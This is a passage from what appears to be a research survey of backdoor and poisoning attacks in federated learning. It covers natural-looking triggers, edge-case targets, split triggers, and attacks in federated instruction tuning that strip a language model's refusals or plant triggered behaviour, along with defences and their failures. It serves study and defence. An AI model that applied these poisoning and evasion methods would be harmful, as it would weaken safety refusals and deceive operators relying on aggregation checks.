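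Timing also affects how quickly the malicious answer fades from the model. In Bhagoji and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker could reinforce the wrong label in every round. It couldn't do so in the test with 100 clients, where the model gave the wrong answer only intermittently. This fits the finding that early backdoors fade quickly, although the honest clients' many correctly labelled sandals may also have contributed. A direct comparison would have to run both attacks on the same network, starting in the same round.

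### Sunglasses and a hat on a stop sign

Tests on images have often used artificial triggers such as a coloured square in the corner. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tried triggers that could appear in a real photograph. In one task, the model identifies celebrities' hair colour, and the attacker wants it to answer "black" for anyone who wears sunglasses. In the other, the model recognises German traffic signs, and the attacker wants it to mistake a stop sign for a different sign when a small blue hat appears just above it.

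As with the pasta sentence, people with no connection to the attacker could trigger the sunglasses backdoor. Someone has to put the hat on the stop sign, but the altered sign would then affect every car that runs the poisoned model and has the sign in its camera's view.

Herath and colleagues used an AI image editor to add the sunglasses and hats to training pictures, so that the items followed the shape and shading of the scene. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The attack, called SABLE, adds two goals to ordinary training on clean and altered pictures. The first is to make the network represent a picture with the trigger very differently from the same picture without it. The second is to keep the malicious update close to the current global model. SABLE also avoids changing weights that matter to the main task, an idea taken from Neurotoxin.

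For comparison, Herath and colleagues ran a simpler attack without these additions, modelled on that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They set its scaling factor to 1, so it is not model replacement. The table gives some of the results for plain averaging and for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-ranked updates. Each pair shows main-task accuracy, then attack success rate.

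| Task and aggregation rule | Accuracy with honest clients only | Simple attack | SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, average | 86.0% | 85.2% / 77.2% | 84.5% / 81.3% |
| Hair colour, Multi-Krum | 87.5% | 89.9% / 52.1% | 79.5% / 84.5% |
| Traffic signs, average | 96.8% | 94.5% / 96.6% | 97.4% / 100% |
| Traffic signs, Multi-Krum | 96.3% | 96.7% / 63.4% | 92.5% / 98.4% |

The hair-colour figures are for the smaller of two networks. With plain averaging, even the simple attack works well, and SABLE's advantage is no larger than the variation between measurements. Under Multi-Krum, SABLE is far more successful than the simple attack, but hair-colour accuracy is eight points lower than with honest clients alone. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, held both attacks to a success rate of about 60 per cent on the same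 network and task.

Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches can greatly underestimate the threat. The experiments support this only indirectly, because both attacks in the table appear to use the same natural-looking triggers. The figures therefore compare two ways of training the malicious client, not natural triggers with artificial ones. The results also lack a success rate for models without a backdoor, which might sometimes answer "black" for a person in sunglasses by mistake.

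A quarter of the clients were malicious, compared with one in 10,000 in the keyboard experiment. They never stopped attacking, so the study does not test how long such a backdoor lasts after an attack ends. Sunglasses are common in photographs, so honest clients would probably have many correctly labelled examples and could remove the backdoor once the attackers left. Few clients are likely to have a picture of a stop sign with a blue hat above it, so that backdoor might last much longer.

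## Rare inputs and the dispute over realistic conditions

In 2019 and 2020, researchers disagreed over whether backdoors would work in a realistic federation. Much of the disagreement was about how many honest clients hold data that contradicts the attacker's.

Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested known attacks using digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each writer was one client with about 100 images, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker picked several writers and wanted the model to classify their 7s as 1s, regardless of how it classified other people's 7s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s.

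The share of malicious clients mattered most. Sun and colleagues compared shares of 3.3 per cent and 0.33 per cent, or about 112 and 11 of the writers. On average, one attacker takes part in every round at the larger share and in every tenth round at the smaller. The attack became less effective as the share fell below 1 per cent, and they concluded that it needs many malicious clients to be reasonably successful.

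Sun and colleagues also tested the attack with 10, 20, 30 and 50 target tasks, counting each chosen writer as a separate task because each has a different style. More tasks made the attack harder, partly because honest clients then held more examples that correct the model.

### Limiting the size of updates

A boosted update is usually much larger than an honest one, so the server can set a maximum size. It measures the length of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $M$:

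$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

In norm clipping, the server scales any update longer than a limit $M$ down to length $M$. If $M$ is 3, it divides an update of length 30 by ten and leaves one of length 2 unchanged. Sun and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows the limit and trains a malicious update to fit within it.

In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting update length to 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to do this alone, but adding a little random noise to each weight weakened the attack further and only slightly reduced accuracy. The noise was weaker than a formal privacy guarantee would normally require. Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

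A short calculation shows how the limit and the share of malicious clients work together. Suppose $m$ clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round. One malicious update can move the global model by at most $M/m$. If the attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of all clients, an average round includes $\varepsilon m$ malicious updates, so the average push per round is at most

$$\varepsilon m \times \frac{M}{m} = \varepsilon M$$

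The amount an attacker can push the model per round is its share multiplied by the limit, regardless of how many clients take part in each round. With a share of 3.3 per cent and a limit of 3, the attacker can push the model by about 0.1 per round. With a share of one in 10,000, it can push by 0.0003. Whether a small push is enough depends on how strongly honest training counteracts it.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough. Sun and colleagues called finding efficient ways to do this an active research problem.

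### Aircraft in one airline's colours

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that the attacker can choose inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. They call these edge cases. Formally, a set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if each of its inputs $x$ has a probability of at most $p$, for some small $p$:

$$P(x) \le p$$

Edge cases are ordinary things that happen to be missing from the usual training and test collections, and a model would normally classify them correctly. The category excludes inputs with a probability of zero, which are easier to detect because they do not belong to the distribution at all.

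| Task | Clients | Chosen inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Aircraft in Southwest Airlines colours | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random |
| Positive and negative tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
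| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence unfavourable |

For the aircraft, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs, kept 49 for testing, and added rotated copies to both sets. They considered one attacker who can change only a client's training data and another who also controls the training program. The second attacker can keep the malicious update within a set size, with or without model replacement.

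They report that malicious shares of 0.5 to 1 per cent were enough to install the backdoors. They then tested defences on the aircraft, digit and tweet tasks, with one malicious client in every tenth round. The attacker who controlled the training program got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on a geometric median. Krum sometimes selected the malicious update, which helped the attack, as in the sandal experiment.

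Poisoned data alone also got past norm clipping and the geometric median. Krum stopped it, and Multi-Krum stopped it for the aircraft but not the tweets. Random noise weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The digit task allows a rough comparison with the 2019 results. Both studies use the same 3,383 writers, 30 clients per round, and an attacker that wants the model to read certain 7s as 1s. Wang and colleagues set a stricter limit of 2, and their attacker appeared in only one round in ten, so its average push was at most about 0.007 per round. That is a fifteenth of the push that was too weak in the earlier test.

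The main difference seems to be the target, since no honest client had the Swedish 7s. The comparison is loose, though, because the networks differed and Wang and colleagues began their attack on a model that was already 88 per cent accurate.

Sun and colleagues had also asked whether spare capacity in a network makes a backdoor easier to insert, and Wang and colleagues found that it does. Wider networks were easier to attack than narrower ones, but the narrower ones were less accurate on the main task.

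### What rarity gives the attacker and what it costs

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of honest data by varying the share of the rare examples that honest clients held with correct labels. The attacker held all the examples in one version, half in another, and a tenth in a third. The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest clients received more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

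Rarity also makes the attack's effect hard to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one picture in 100,000 shows an aircraft in a certain airline's colours. A test set of 10,000 pictures has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Even if it includes one and the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A training set of 50,000 pictures would contain half an example on average, so training on it would do very little to correct the model.

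The same frequency limits what the attacker gains. If the model classifies ten million pictures a day, it makes the chosen mistake about 100 times. If the attacker picks something ten times rarer, the mistake becomes harder to find and correct, but it happens only ten times a day. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edge-case backdoors are unlikely to take effect often or to reach many users, but they are more concerned about serious failures for small groups.

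How much this limits the attacker depends on who supplies the inputs. A spammer can put a rare trigger word into every message, so the attack works whenever the spammer needs it, even if the word seldom appears in honest mail. A company that wants keyboards to recommend its brand has to wait for users to type the trigger, so few people will see the recommendation if the trigger is rare.

A rare target can also be worthwhile if a single input is valuable enough, as with the rival's bid in the attack on SpamBayes. The airline example offers a less convincing motive, since it is hard to see who would profit from a model that classifies Southwest aircraft as trucks.

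### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that backdoors are hard to prevent. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a model is vulnerable to adversarial examples (the slightly altered inputs used in evasion), a small change to its weights is enough to give it a backdoor.

Take a network in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights. Let $h(x)$ be the numbers that reach one particular layer when the input is $x$, and let $W$ be that layer's weights. Suppose that for each of the attacker's inputs $x$ there is a slightly altered version $\tilde{x}$ that gets the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for new weights $W'$ that satisfy

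$$W'h(x) = W h(x) \quad \text{for the ordinary inputs,}$$

$$W'h(x) = W h(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{for the attacker's inputs.}$$

With these weights, the layer produces the same output for an unaltered aircraft as it previously did for the altered one, so the later layers give the attacker's answer. The model's answers for all the ordinary inputs in the equations stay the same.

These are linear equations. They have a solution if the vectors $h(x)$ for all the inputs are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If each alteration is shorter than $\epsilon$, the attacker has $N$ inputs, and no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1, then some solution satisfies

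$$\lVert W' - W\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{N}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the vectors $h(x)$. It is close to zero when those vectors are nearly linearly dependent. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, four chosen inputs require a change of at most 0.2. For 100 inputs the bound is 1, and the layer's weights may themselves be no larger than that.

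Linear independence is a strong requirement, although Wang and colleagues call the conditions mild. A layer that receives 500 numbers can have at most 500 linearly independent input vectors. To cover the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the layer would need to receive at least 50,000 numbers, plus one for each of the attacker's pictures. With a narrower layer, the theorem can guarantee protection for only a small sample of ordinary inputs.

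The theorem also depends mostly on the independence condition. When it holds, the equations can be solved for any outputs, so a backdoor exists even if the model has no adversarial examples, as long as some input gets the desired answer. The adversarial examples keep the change to the weights small. The theorem also does not show that a client could bring the global model to these weights through training and averaging.

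A second inequality supports the choice of unusual inputs. If an attacker's input and an ordinary input produce nearly the same $h(x)$ but must get different outputs, the attacker has to change the weights by a large amount. An aircraft whose $h(x)$ differs from that of the other aircraft in the data is therefore an easier target.

Two further results concern detection. The first assumes that the defender knows the correct answer for every possible input and wants to find out whether the model ever departs from it. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They show how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logical puzzle, into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution. An efficient way to tell whether such a network ever outputs anything else would therefore solve all these puzzles efficiently.

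This is a statement about the worst case, so it does not show that backdoors in ordinary trained networks are hard to find. A defender may also be satisfied with strong evidence instead of certainty about every possible input. Models without backdoors make mistakes too, so a wrong answer is not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

The other result describes two networks that differ only on a tiny region of inputs. A defender who starts from random inputs and follows the slope of the model's output would almost never reach that region. The proof in the 2020 preprint contains an error. It draws each of an input's $n$ numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and places the backdoor where their average is at least 1/2, but that region contains half of all inputs.

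Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then limits the region's share to at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than one in $10^{42}$ for a picture of 784 pixels. But the argument still assumes that the defender searches at random, and someone who suspects a certain airline can test photographs of its aircraft instead.

### The attacks under common settings

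The two sides of the dispute used different data, targets and numbers of attackers. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many attacks and defences under common settings. Malicious clients made up 10 per cent of the total, and the server selected them at random like any others. The malicious clients attacked an already trained model for 300 rounds, then honest clients trained it for another 300.

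The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The number in brackets is how many rounds the rate stayed above 50 per cent after the attack ended. In the "split mark" attack, each malicious client trains on a different part of the mark.

| Data and aggregation rule | Whole mark | Split mark | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 58.2% (263) | 37.8% (0) | 46.6% (0) |
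| CIFAR-10, norm clipping | 48.9% (127) | 9.5% (0) | 46.8% (0) |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 5.1% (0) | 1.8% (0) | 32.5% (0) |
| Handwriting, average | 65.2% (48) | 0.2% (0) | 91.6% (198) |
| Handwriting, norm clipping | 66.9% (51) | 0.2% (0) | 93.8% (184) |
| Handwriting, Krum | 0.2% (0) | 0.1% (0) | 96.5% (132) |

Norm clipping made little difference to edge-case attacks that continued over many rounds, but it stopped a single-round boosted attack that used a whole mark. Clipping cut that attack's success from 99.4 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6 to 0.5 per cent on handwriting. This partly reconciles the earlier findings. Limiting the size of updates prevents one client from taking over the model in a single round, but a group of clients that takes part repeatedly can stay within the limit and still install a backdoor.

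Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than backdoors with a fixed mark, and the handwriting results support this. The CIFAR-10 figures are a poor test of durability, though they appear to show the opposite, because the edge-case attack barely reached 50 per cent success at its peak and so had almost no lifespan to measure. Dao and colleagues also call Krum reliable against repeated attacks, which does not fit the edge-case attack's 96.5 per cent success on handwriting.

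The most successful attacks in the comparison optimised the mark itself. One of them, IBA, reached a 100 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 under nearly every aggregation rule. But its marks already had a success rate of up to 60 per cent before the attacker poisoned anything, so much of what looks like a backdoor in this case is evasion.

Dao and colleagues found errors in earlier experiments as well. Most of the attack code they examined added the mark after rescaling the picture's pixel values, although a mark on a real picture would be there before rescaling. They also report that the Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. In their own runs, Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether all malicious clients shared one dataset. The long lifespans of Neurotoxin's backdoors may therefore be partly due to the original set-up.

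### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

The split mark comes from a 2020 paper by Xie and colleagues, who called their method the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. Four malicious clients each train on one piece of a mark, and the finished model responds to the whole mark. Xie and colleagues reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one attacker train on the complete mark. DBA became a standard test for defences.

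Dao and colleagues found the opposite, as the table shows, and attribute the difference to timing. Xie and colleagues had all four attackers take part in the same rounds, which rarely happens when clients are selected at random. When Dao and colleagues recreated those conditions, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, identified a more basic problem. The original comparison set four attackers with pieces of the mark against one attacker with the whole mark, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the mark was split. None of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors they reviewed had compared a split mark with a whole mark used by the same attackers.

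Their experiments separate the two effects. The main ones had 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and three versions of the attack:

- one attacker with the whole mark
- four attackers, each with the whole mark
- four attackers, each with one piece

Lian and colleagues simulated 875 training runs, including some with 14 attackers. Within each comparison, they kept the clients, data and order of selection the same. Going from one attacker to four shows the effect of adding attackers, and giving those four pieces of the mark instead of the whole shows the effect of splitting the mark.

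Adding attackers raised the success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the mark changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when attackers with split and whole marks had an equal chance to tune their training. In a partial repeat of Xie and colleagues' experiment, the split attack beat a single attacker who took part once by 8.5 points after 100 honest rounds. But four attackers with the whole mark beat that single attacker by 22.8 points, and one attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

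Splitting the mark helped when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, splitting raised the success rate by 16.6 points when the pieces were in the four corners of the picture, but lowered it by 9.6 points with Xie and colleagues' compact mark. Lian and colleagues do not know whether the distance between the pieces or their position causes this difference.

Lian and colleagues also found that, after split training, the model responds to single pieces of the mark. The best piece was typically 86 per cent as effective as the whole mark, compared with 19 per cent after training on the whole mark. A defence tested only on the complete mark might therefore leave a working piece behind, although this did not happen with the three repair methods they tried.

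Splitting the mark did not get more malicious updates past the aggregation defences. Under norm clipping with noise, set weak enough to lower accuracy by less than one point, four attackers had a success rate on CIFAR-10 of 71.5 per cent using the whole mark and 60.7 per cent using pieces. The experiments cover only patches on images, with five repetitions each, and Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing the main results. The effect of adding attackers is better established, and it agrees with what Sun and colleagues observed in 2019.

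### How many clients an attacker could control

If success depends so heavily on the number of attackers, it matters how many clients someone could really take over. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, in systems in everyday use, the practical maximum is about 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google. The limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

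Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling one client in 10,000 would mean controlling 100,000 phones. At the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, the phones alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into them, hide the malicious software from security checks and update it whenever the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker could reach many more phones, but would probably control the server too.

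The last column below applies the shares from the experiments to a billion phones.

| Experiment | Simulated clients | Malicious share | The same share of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, keyboard | 83,293 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 0.33% and 3.3% | 3.3 and 33 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 80,000 | 0.5 to 1% | 5 to 10 million |
| Lian and colleagues, four attackers | 100 | 4% | 40 million |
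| Dao and colleagues | 100 and 3,550 | 10% | 100 million |

Only the keyboard experiment stays within the suggested limit for model poisoning. But the larger shares are easy to reach in a small federation, where one dishonest member out of ten is 10 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among banks or hospitals, which have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. These safeguards make an attack less likely but do not limit its effect if one occurs.

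Their own experiments concern untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients lowered accuracy on handwriting from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent. Model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of clients lowered it to 73.4 per cent, a considerable drop for a system they describe as highly robust. With simple defences such as norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

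These results do not carry over to targeted attacks. Every honest client's training counteracts an attempt to spoil the model's answers everywhere, but it does little to counteract an attack on rare inputs. The estimates of how many devices an attacker could control still apply, since a phone costs the same whatever the attacker uses it for.

With a share of 0.01 per cent and a size limit of 3, the attacker's average push is 0.0003 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, this could add up to 3 if nothing reversed it. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who rarely took part still installed their backdoor when training ran long enough, but the lowest rate they tried was one round in 100. A convincing test for phones would have to combine a share this small, a limit on update size and a rare target over a very long training run.

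All these experiments are simulations, so they do not show whether targeted poisoning has occurred in a deployed federated system. Bursztein's account of attacks on Gmail's spam classifier describes real poisoning attempts, but those attackers filed false user reports rather than sending model updates.

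## A language model that stays helpful and loses its refusals

In the cases so far, the attacker wanted a wrong answer for one picture, one phrase or one rare kind of input. A client helping to train a language model can have a broader aim, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, using a model that ten clients trained together. The model answered ordinary questions about as well as before but complied with many more harmful requests.

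### Federated instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it on pairs of instructions and good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. This second stage is instruction tuning. In the federated version, organisations that cannot share their pairs each train a copy of the model on their own. For an instruction $x$ and an answer made up of the words $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss is

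$$\ell(w;x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_w(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss is small when the model gives each word of the answer a high probability, given the instruction and the words before it.

A model with billions of weights is expensive to train and to send back and forth. Clients therefore usually leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

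$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $r$ is a small number called the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 32, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have a sixty-fourth as many entries as $W$. For a model of 6.7 billion weights, *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 16.8 million trainable weights, or 0.25 per cent. The clients and the server exchange only the adapters, which the server averages after each round.

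### Training for compliance

The honest clients' data contain ordinary questions with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The malicious clients poison their data but do not boost their updates. Their data contain only harmful requests with answers that comply. Some of these pairs came from a public safety collection and others from another language model.

The attacker's objective in the first section had one term for ordinary data and one for the chosen inputs. Ye and colleagues' attacker trains only on the chosen inputs. The honest clients train the model on ordinary data, and even the malicious examples teach it to answer in detail.

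Three of the ten clients were malicious. Each client held 500 examples, and the server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. Training started from the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. This version has had no safety training, so the model could learn to refuse only from the honest clients' data. The attack therefore kept the model from learning to refuse, rather than removing refusals it already had.

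Ye and colleagues measured safety with AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They searched the answers for set phrases and, in a separate test, used a language model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. They measured helpfulness with the first questions of MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Each cell below shows the result without the attack, then with it.

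| Honest data | Malicious data | Safe by phrase test | Safe by classifier | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Public | 82.9% → 49.8% | 66.2% → 26.0% | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 82.9% → 43.3% | 66.2% → 11.4% | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | Public | 79.0% → 38.7% | 43.3% → 12.3% | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 79.0% → 30.6% | 43.3% → 5.8% | 4.75 → 4.40 |

A single malicious client caused much of the damage. With WildChat and the public malicious data, one client lowered the phrase score from 79 to 55 per cent, and two to four lowered it to between 34 and 39 per cent.

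### A broad change without a trigger

A model that has lost its refusals complies whenever someone makes a harmful request, so the operator can detect the problem by sending the global model a list of such requests, even under secure aggregation. A backdoor is harder to find because the operator does not know the trigger.

A helpfulness test would not reveal the attack, because the largest drop in the table is 0.35 points and in one case there is none. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) likewise notes that, in fine-tuning generally, a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals without affecting its scores on ordinary tasks.

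The operator also needs to know what safety test score to expect after honest training. After honest training on WildChat, the classifier rated only 43 per cent of the model's answers safe, while the phrase test gave 79 per cent for the same model. An operator who saw only the lower figure might wrongly suspect an attack.

### Comparing the clients' updates

Ye and colleagues tried six aggregation defences, including Krum and the median. In the main tests, the best of them raised the classifier score by 5.4 points and the phrase score by 15 points, which left both far below their values without an attack. (The paper's abstract gives 4 points as the largest improvement, which does not match its tables.)

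The proposed explanation for the failure is that honest and malicious clients have similar training goals. Both train the model to answer questions directly and in detail, but the malicious clients use harmful questions. In a test with five kinds of data, the malicious clients' updates did not form a separate group, and Krum wrongly gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

The sampling also put the defences at a disadvantage. Each round draws three clients from a pool of seven honest and three malicious ones, so the malicious clients outnumber the honest ones in about 18 per cent of rounds. Krum's guarantee never applied, because it requires at least five clients in a round to tolerate one attacker. When only two of the ten clients were malicious, a filter called DnC raised the phrase score from 36 to 57 per cent, a much larger gain than with three.

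### Repair after training

Ye and colleagues repaired the finished model instead of looking for the malicious clients. After the last round, the server trained the averaged adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, some with ordinary questions and helpful answers, others with harmful requests and safe answers. They compared three sources for these examples: existing collections, another language model, and the attacked model itself, which they prompted with a reminder to answer safely. The table gives the share of answers that the classifier rated safe.

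| Honest / malicious data | No attack | Attack | Repair: existing data | Repair: another model | Repair: same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat / public | 66.2% | 26.0% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 72.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat / generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 34.3% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
| WildChat / public | 43.3% | 12.3% | 17.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% |
| WildChat / generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 72.5% | 62.1% |

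Repair worked best with examples from another model. With them, the classifier rated the repaired model safer than an unattacked model, although the phrase score was still slightly lower in three of the four cases. Helpfulness with LMSYS-Chat was about the same as before the attack, but with WildChat it was 0.4 to 0.6 points lower.

The repair is ordinary safety training and does not specifically undo the attack. When Ye and colleagues applied it to an unattacked WildChat model, the classifier score rose from 43 to 75 per cent. The repair is practical because the operator knows which behaviour to restore. An operator who suspects a backdoor would have to guess the trigger to build equally useful examples. Too much refusal training could make the model refuse harmless requests, and Ye and colleagues did not count those refusals separately.

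### The attack on newer models

The 2024 version of *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* used only Llama2 as its base model. The 2025 version added Mistral-7B. On that model, the attack lowered the phrase score from 90 to 46 per cent, and the repair raised it back to 89 per cent.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the Llama model, two malicious clients out of ten cut the classifier score from 76 to 21 per cent with LMSYS-Chat and the public malicious data. Helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so an operator who looked only at that score might have thought the model had improved. (Tao and colleagues used a different model to grade the answers, so these helpfulness scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

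None of the seven aggregation defences raised the classifier score by more than 6 points when three clients were malicious, so the 2024 finding that such defences fail also holds for these newer models. But Tao and colleagues also sampled three clients per round, so their test has the same weakness.

Ye and colleagues' claim that filtering malicious clients by their updates is "currently unsolvable" has held up less well. Tao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to recognise malicious updates from the adapter's changes in the first layer of the model:

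$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

The vector $\tilde{x}$ contains these changes, scaled to length 1. The weights $a$ and the constant $c$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the update is malicious. With the best version of this defence, the classifier score for the Llama model's answers was 77 per cent with LMSYS-Chat and 51 per cent with WildChat, about the same as without an attack.

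The labelled examples probably explain the difference. A general distance measure treats all directions in an update alike, while this detector learns which directions separate malicious clients from benign ones. But the operator has to produce malicious updates in advance, and Tao and colleagues made theirs from other parts of the datasets that the simulated attackers used. An attack that uses quite different data might be harder to recognise.

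Tao and colleagues also note that the detector needs every client to start its adapter from the same random values, may not work on another model, and becomes less reliable as training changes the global model. Their best version avoids the last problem by giving each client a second adapter used only for detection. This doubles the number of trainable weights and relies on each client to train the second adapter as instructed, which a malicious client may not do.

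### Triggers in federated language models

Chen and colleagues tested attacks with triggers on three models with about 7 billion weights each. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained version of Llama 2. Each range covers five ways of building the backdoor.

| Attacker's goal | Average, no trigger | Average, with trigger | FLAME, with trigger | FedGraph, with trigger |
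|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 0–3% | 44–92% | 49–88% | 0% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0–1% | 40–91% | 39–89% | 0–18% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% | 37–55% | 1–21% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 37–51% | 67–74% | 73–80% | 37–46% |

The attacks with the first two goals produced real backdoors, because the behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger. But the trigger made little difference to whether the model complied with harmful requests. That attack was meant to be secret, but it caused a general loss of refusals like the one in Ye and colleagues' study, so an ordinary safety test would reveal it. Perhaps the training data had too few refusals to teach the model to comply only when the trigger was present.

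The last row needs a different baseline. The task has two labels, so a model without a backdoor would often give the attacker's label because it was correct. A rate of about 40 per cent under FedGraph may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone. Chen and colleagues write that their defence consistently brings attack success below 10 per cent, but other rows in the table also have higher values.

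FedGraph looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, because the malicious clients in this experiment share one goal while honest clients have different data. The server links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and excludes clients that do not fit the largest group. The method needs an honest majority and cannot work under secure aggregation.

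*FedGraph* and Ye and colleagues' study seem to disagree about whether malicious updates resemble each other, but they deal with different attacks. In the backdoor attacks that *FedGraph* addresses, every malicious client trains the model to give the same narrow response. Ye and colleagues' malicious clients trained on varied requests and answers, which came from two sources when the study tested how similar the updates were.

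A topic can also serve as a trigger. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals so that the shared model refuses to discuss a subject they have chosen. When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, both helpfulness and safety tended to fall, because fewer clients were left to supply good examples of either.

### Poisoned data on honest clients

A federated language model can acquire a backdoor even when no client is malicious. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) consider an attacker who publishes poisoned examples that honest clients later collect. They tested two 7-billion-weight models on trivia questions, with ten clients and 100 rounds.

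When 10 per cent of every client's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate was 93 to 99.5 per cent. At 2 per cent poisoned, it was above 70 per cent. Spreading the poisoned examples across more clients helped the attacker. When only one of the ten clients had 10 per cent poisoned data, the success rate was below 1 per cent, and when four did, it was a little over 60 per cent. Those four clients hold twice as many poisoned examples in total as ten clients with 2 per cent each, but the backdoor worked less often.

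An ordinary word worked about as well as a trigger made of rare strings. This differs from the result in the toy spam filter, where honest training cancelled the attack on a common word. Few trivia questions are likely to contain the word that Zhao and colleagues chose, so honest examples would rarely have corrected the model.

To follow the backdoor during training, they split the combined update $\Delta$ into two parts. One part, $\Delta_{\text{bd}}$, lies along the average difference between affected and unaffected clients, and the rest mostly reflects the main task. They then compare the squared lengths:

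$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{bd}}\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_{\text{bd}}\rVert^2}$$

This ratio rises quickly, peaks and then falls. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples have a low loss and change the model little, so the affected clients' updates start to look like everyone else's. A real server could not calculate the ratio because it does not know which clients are affected, but the pattern suggests that checks on updates are most likely to work early in training.

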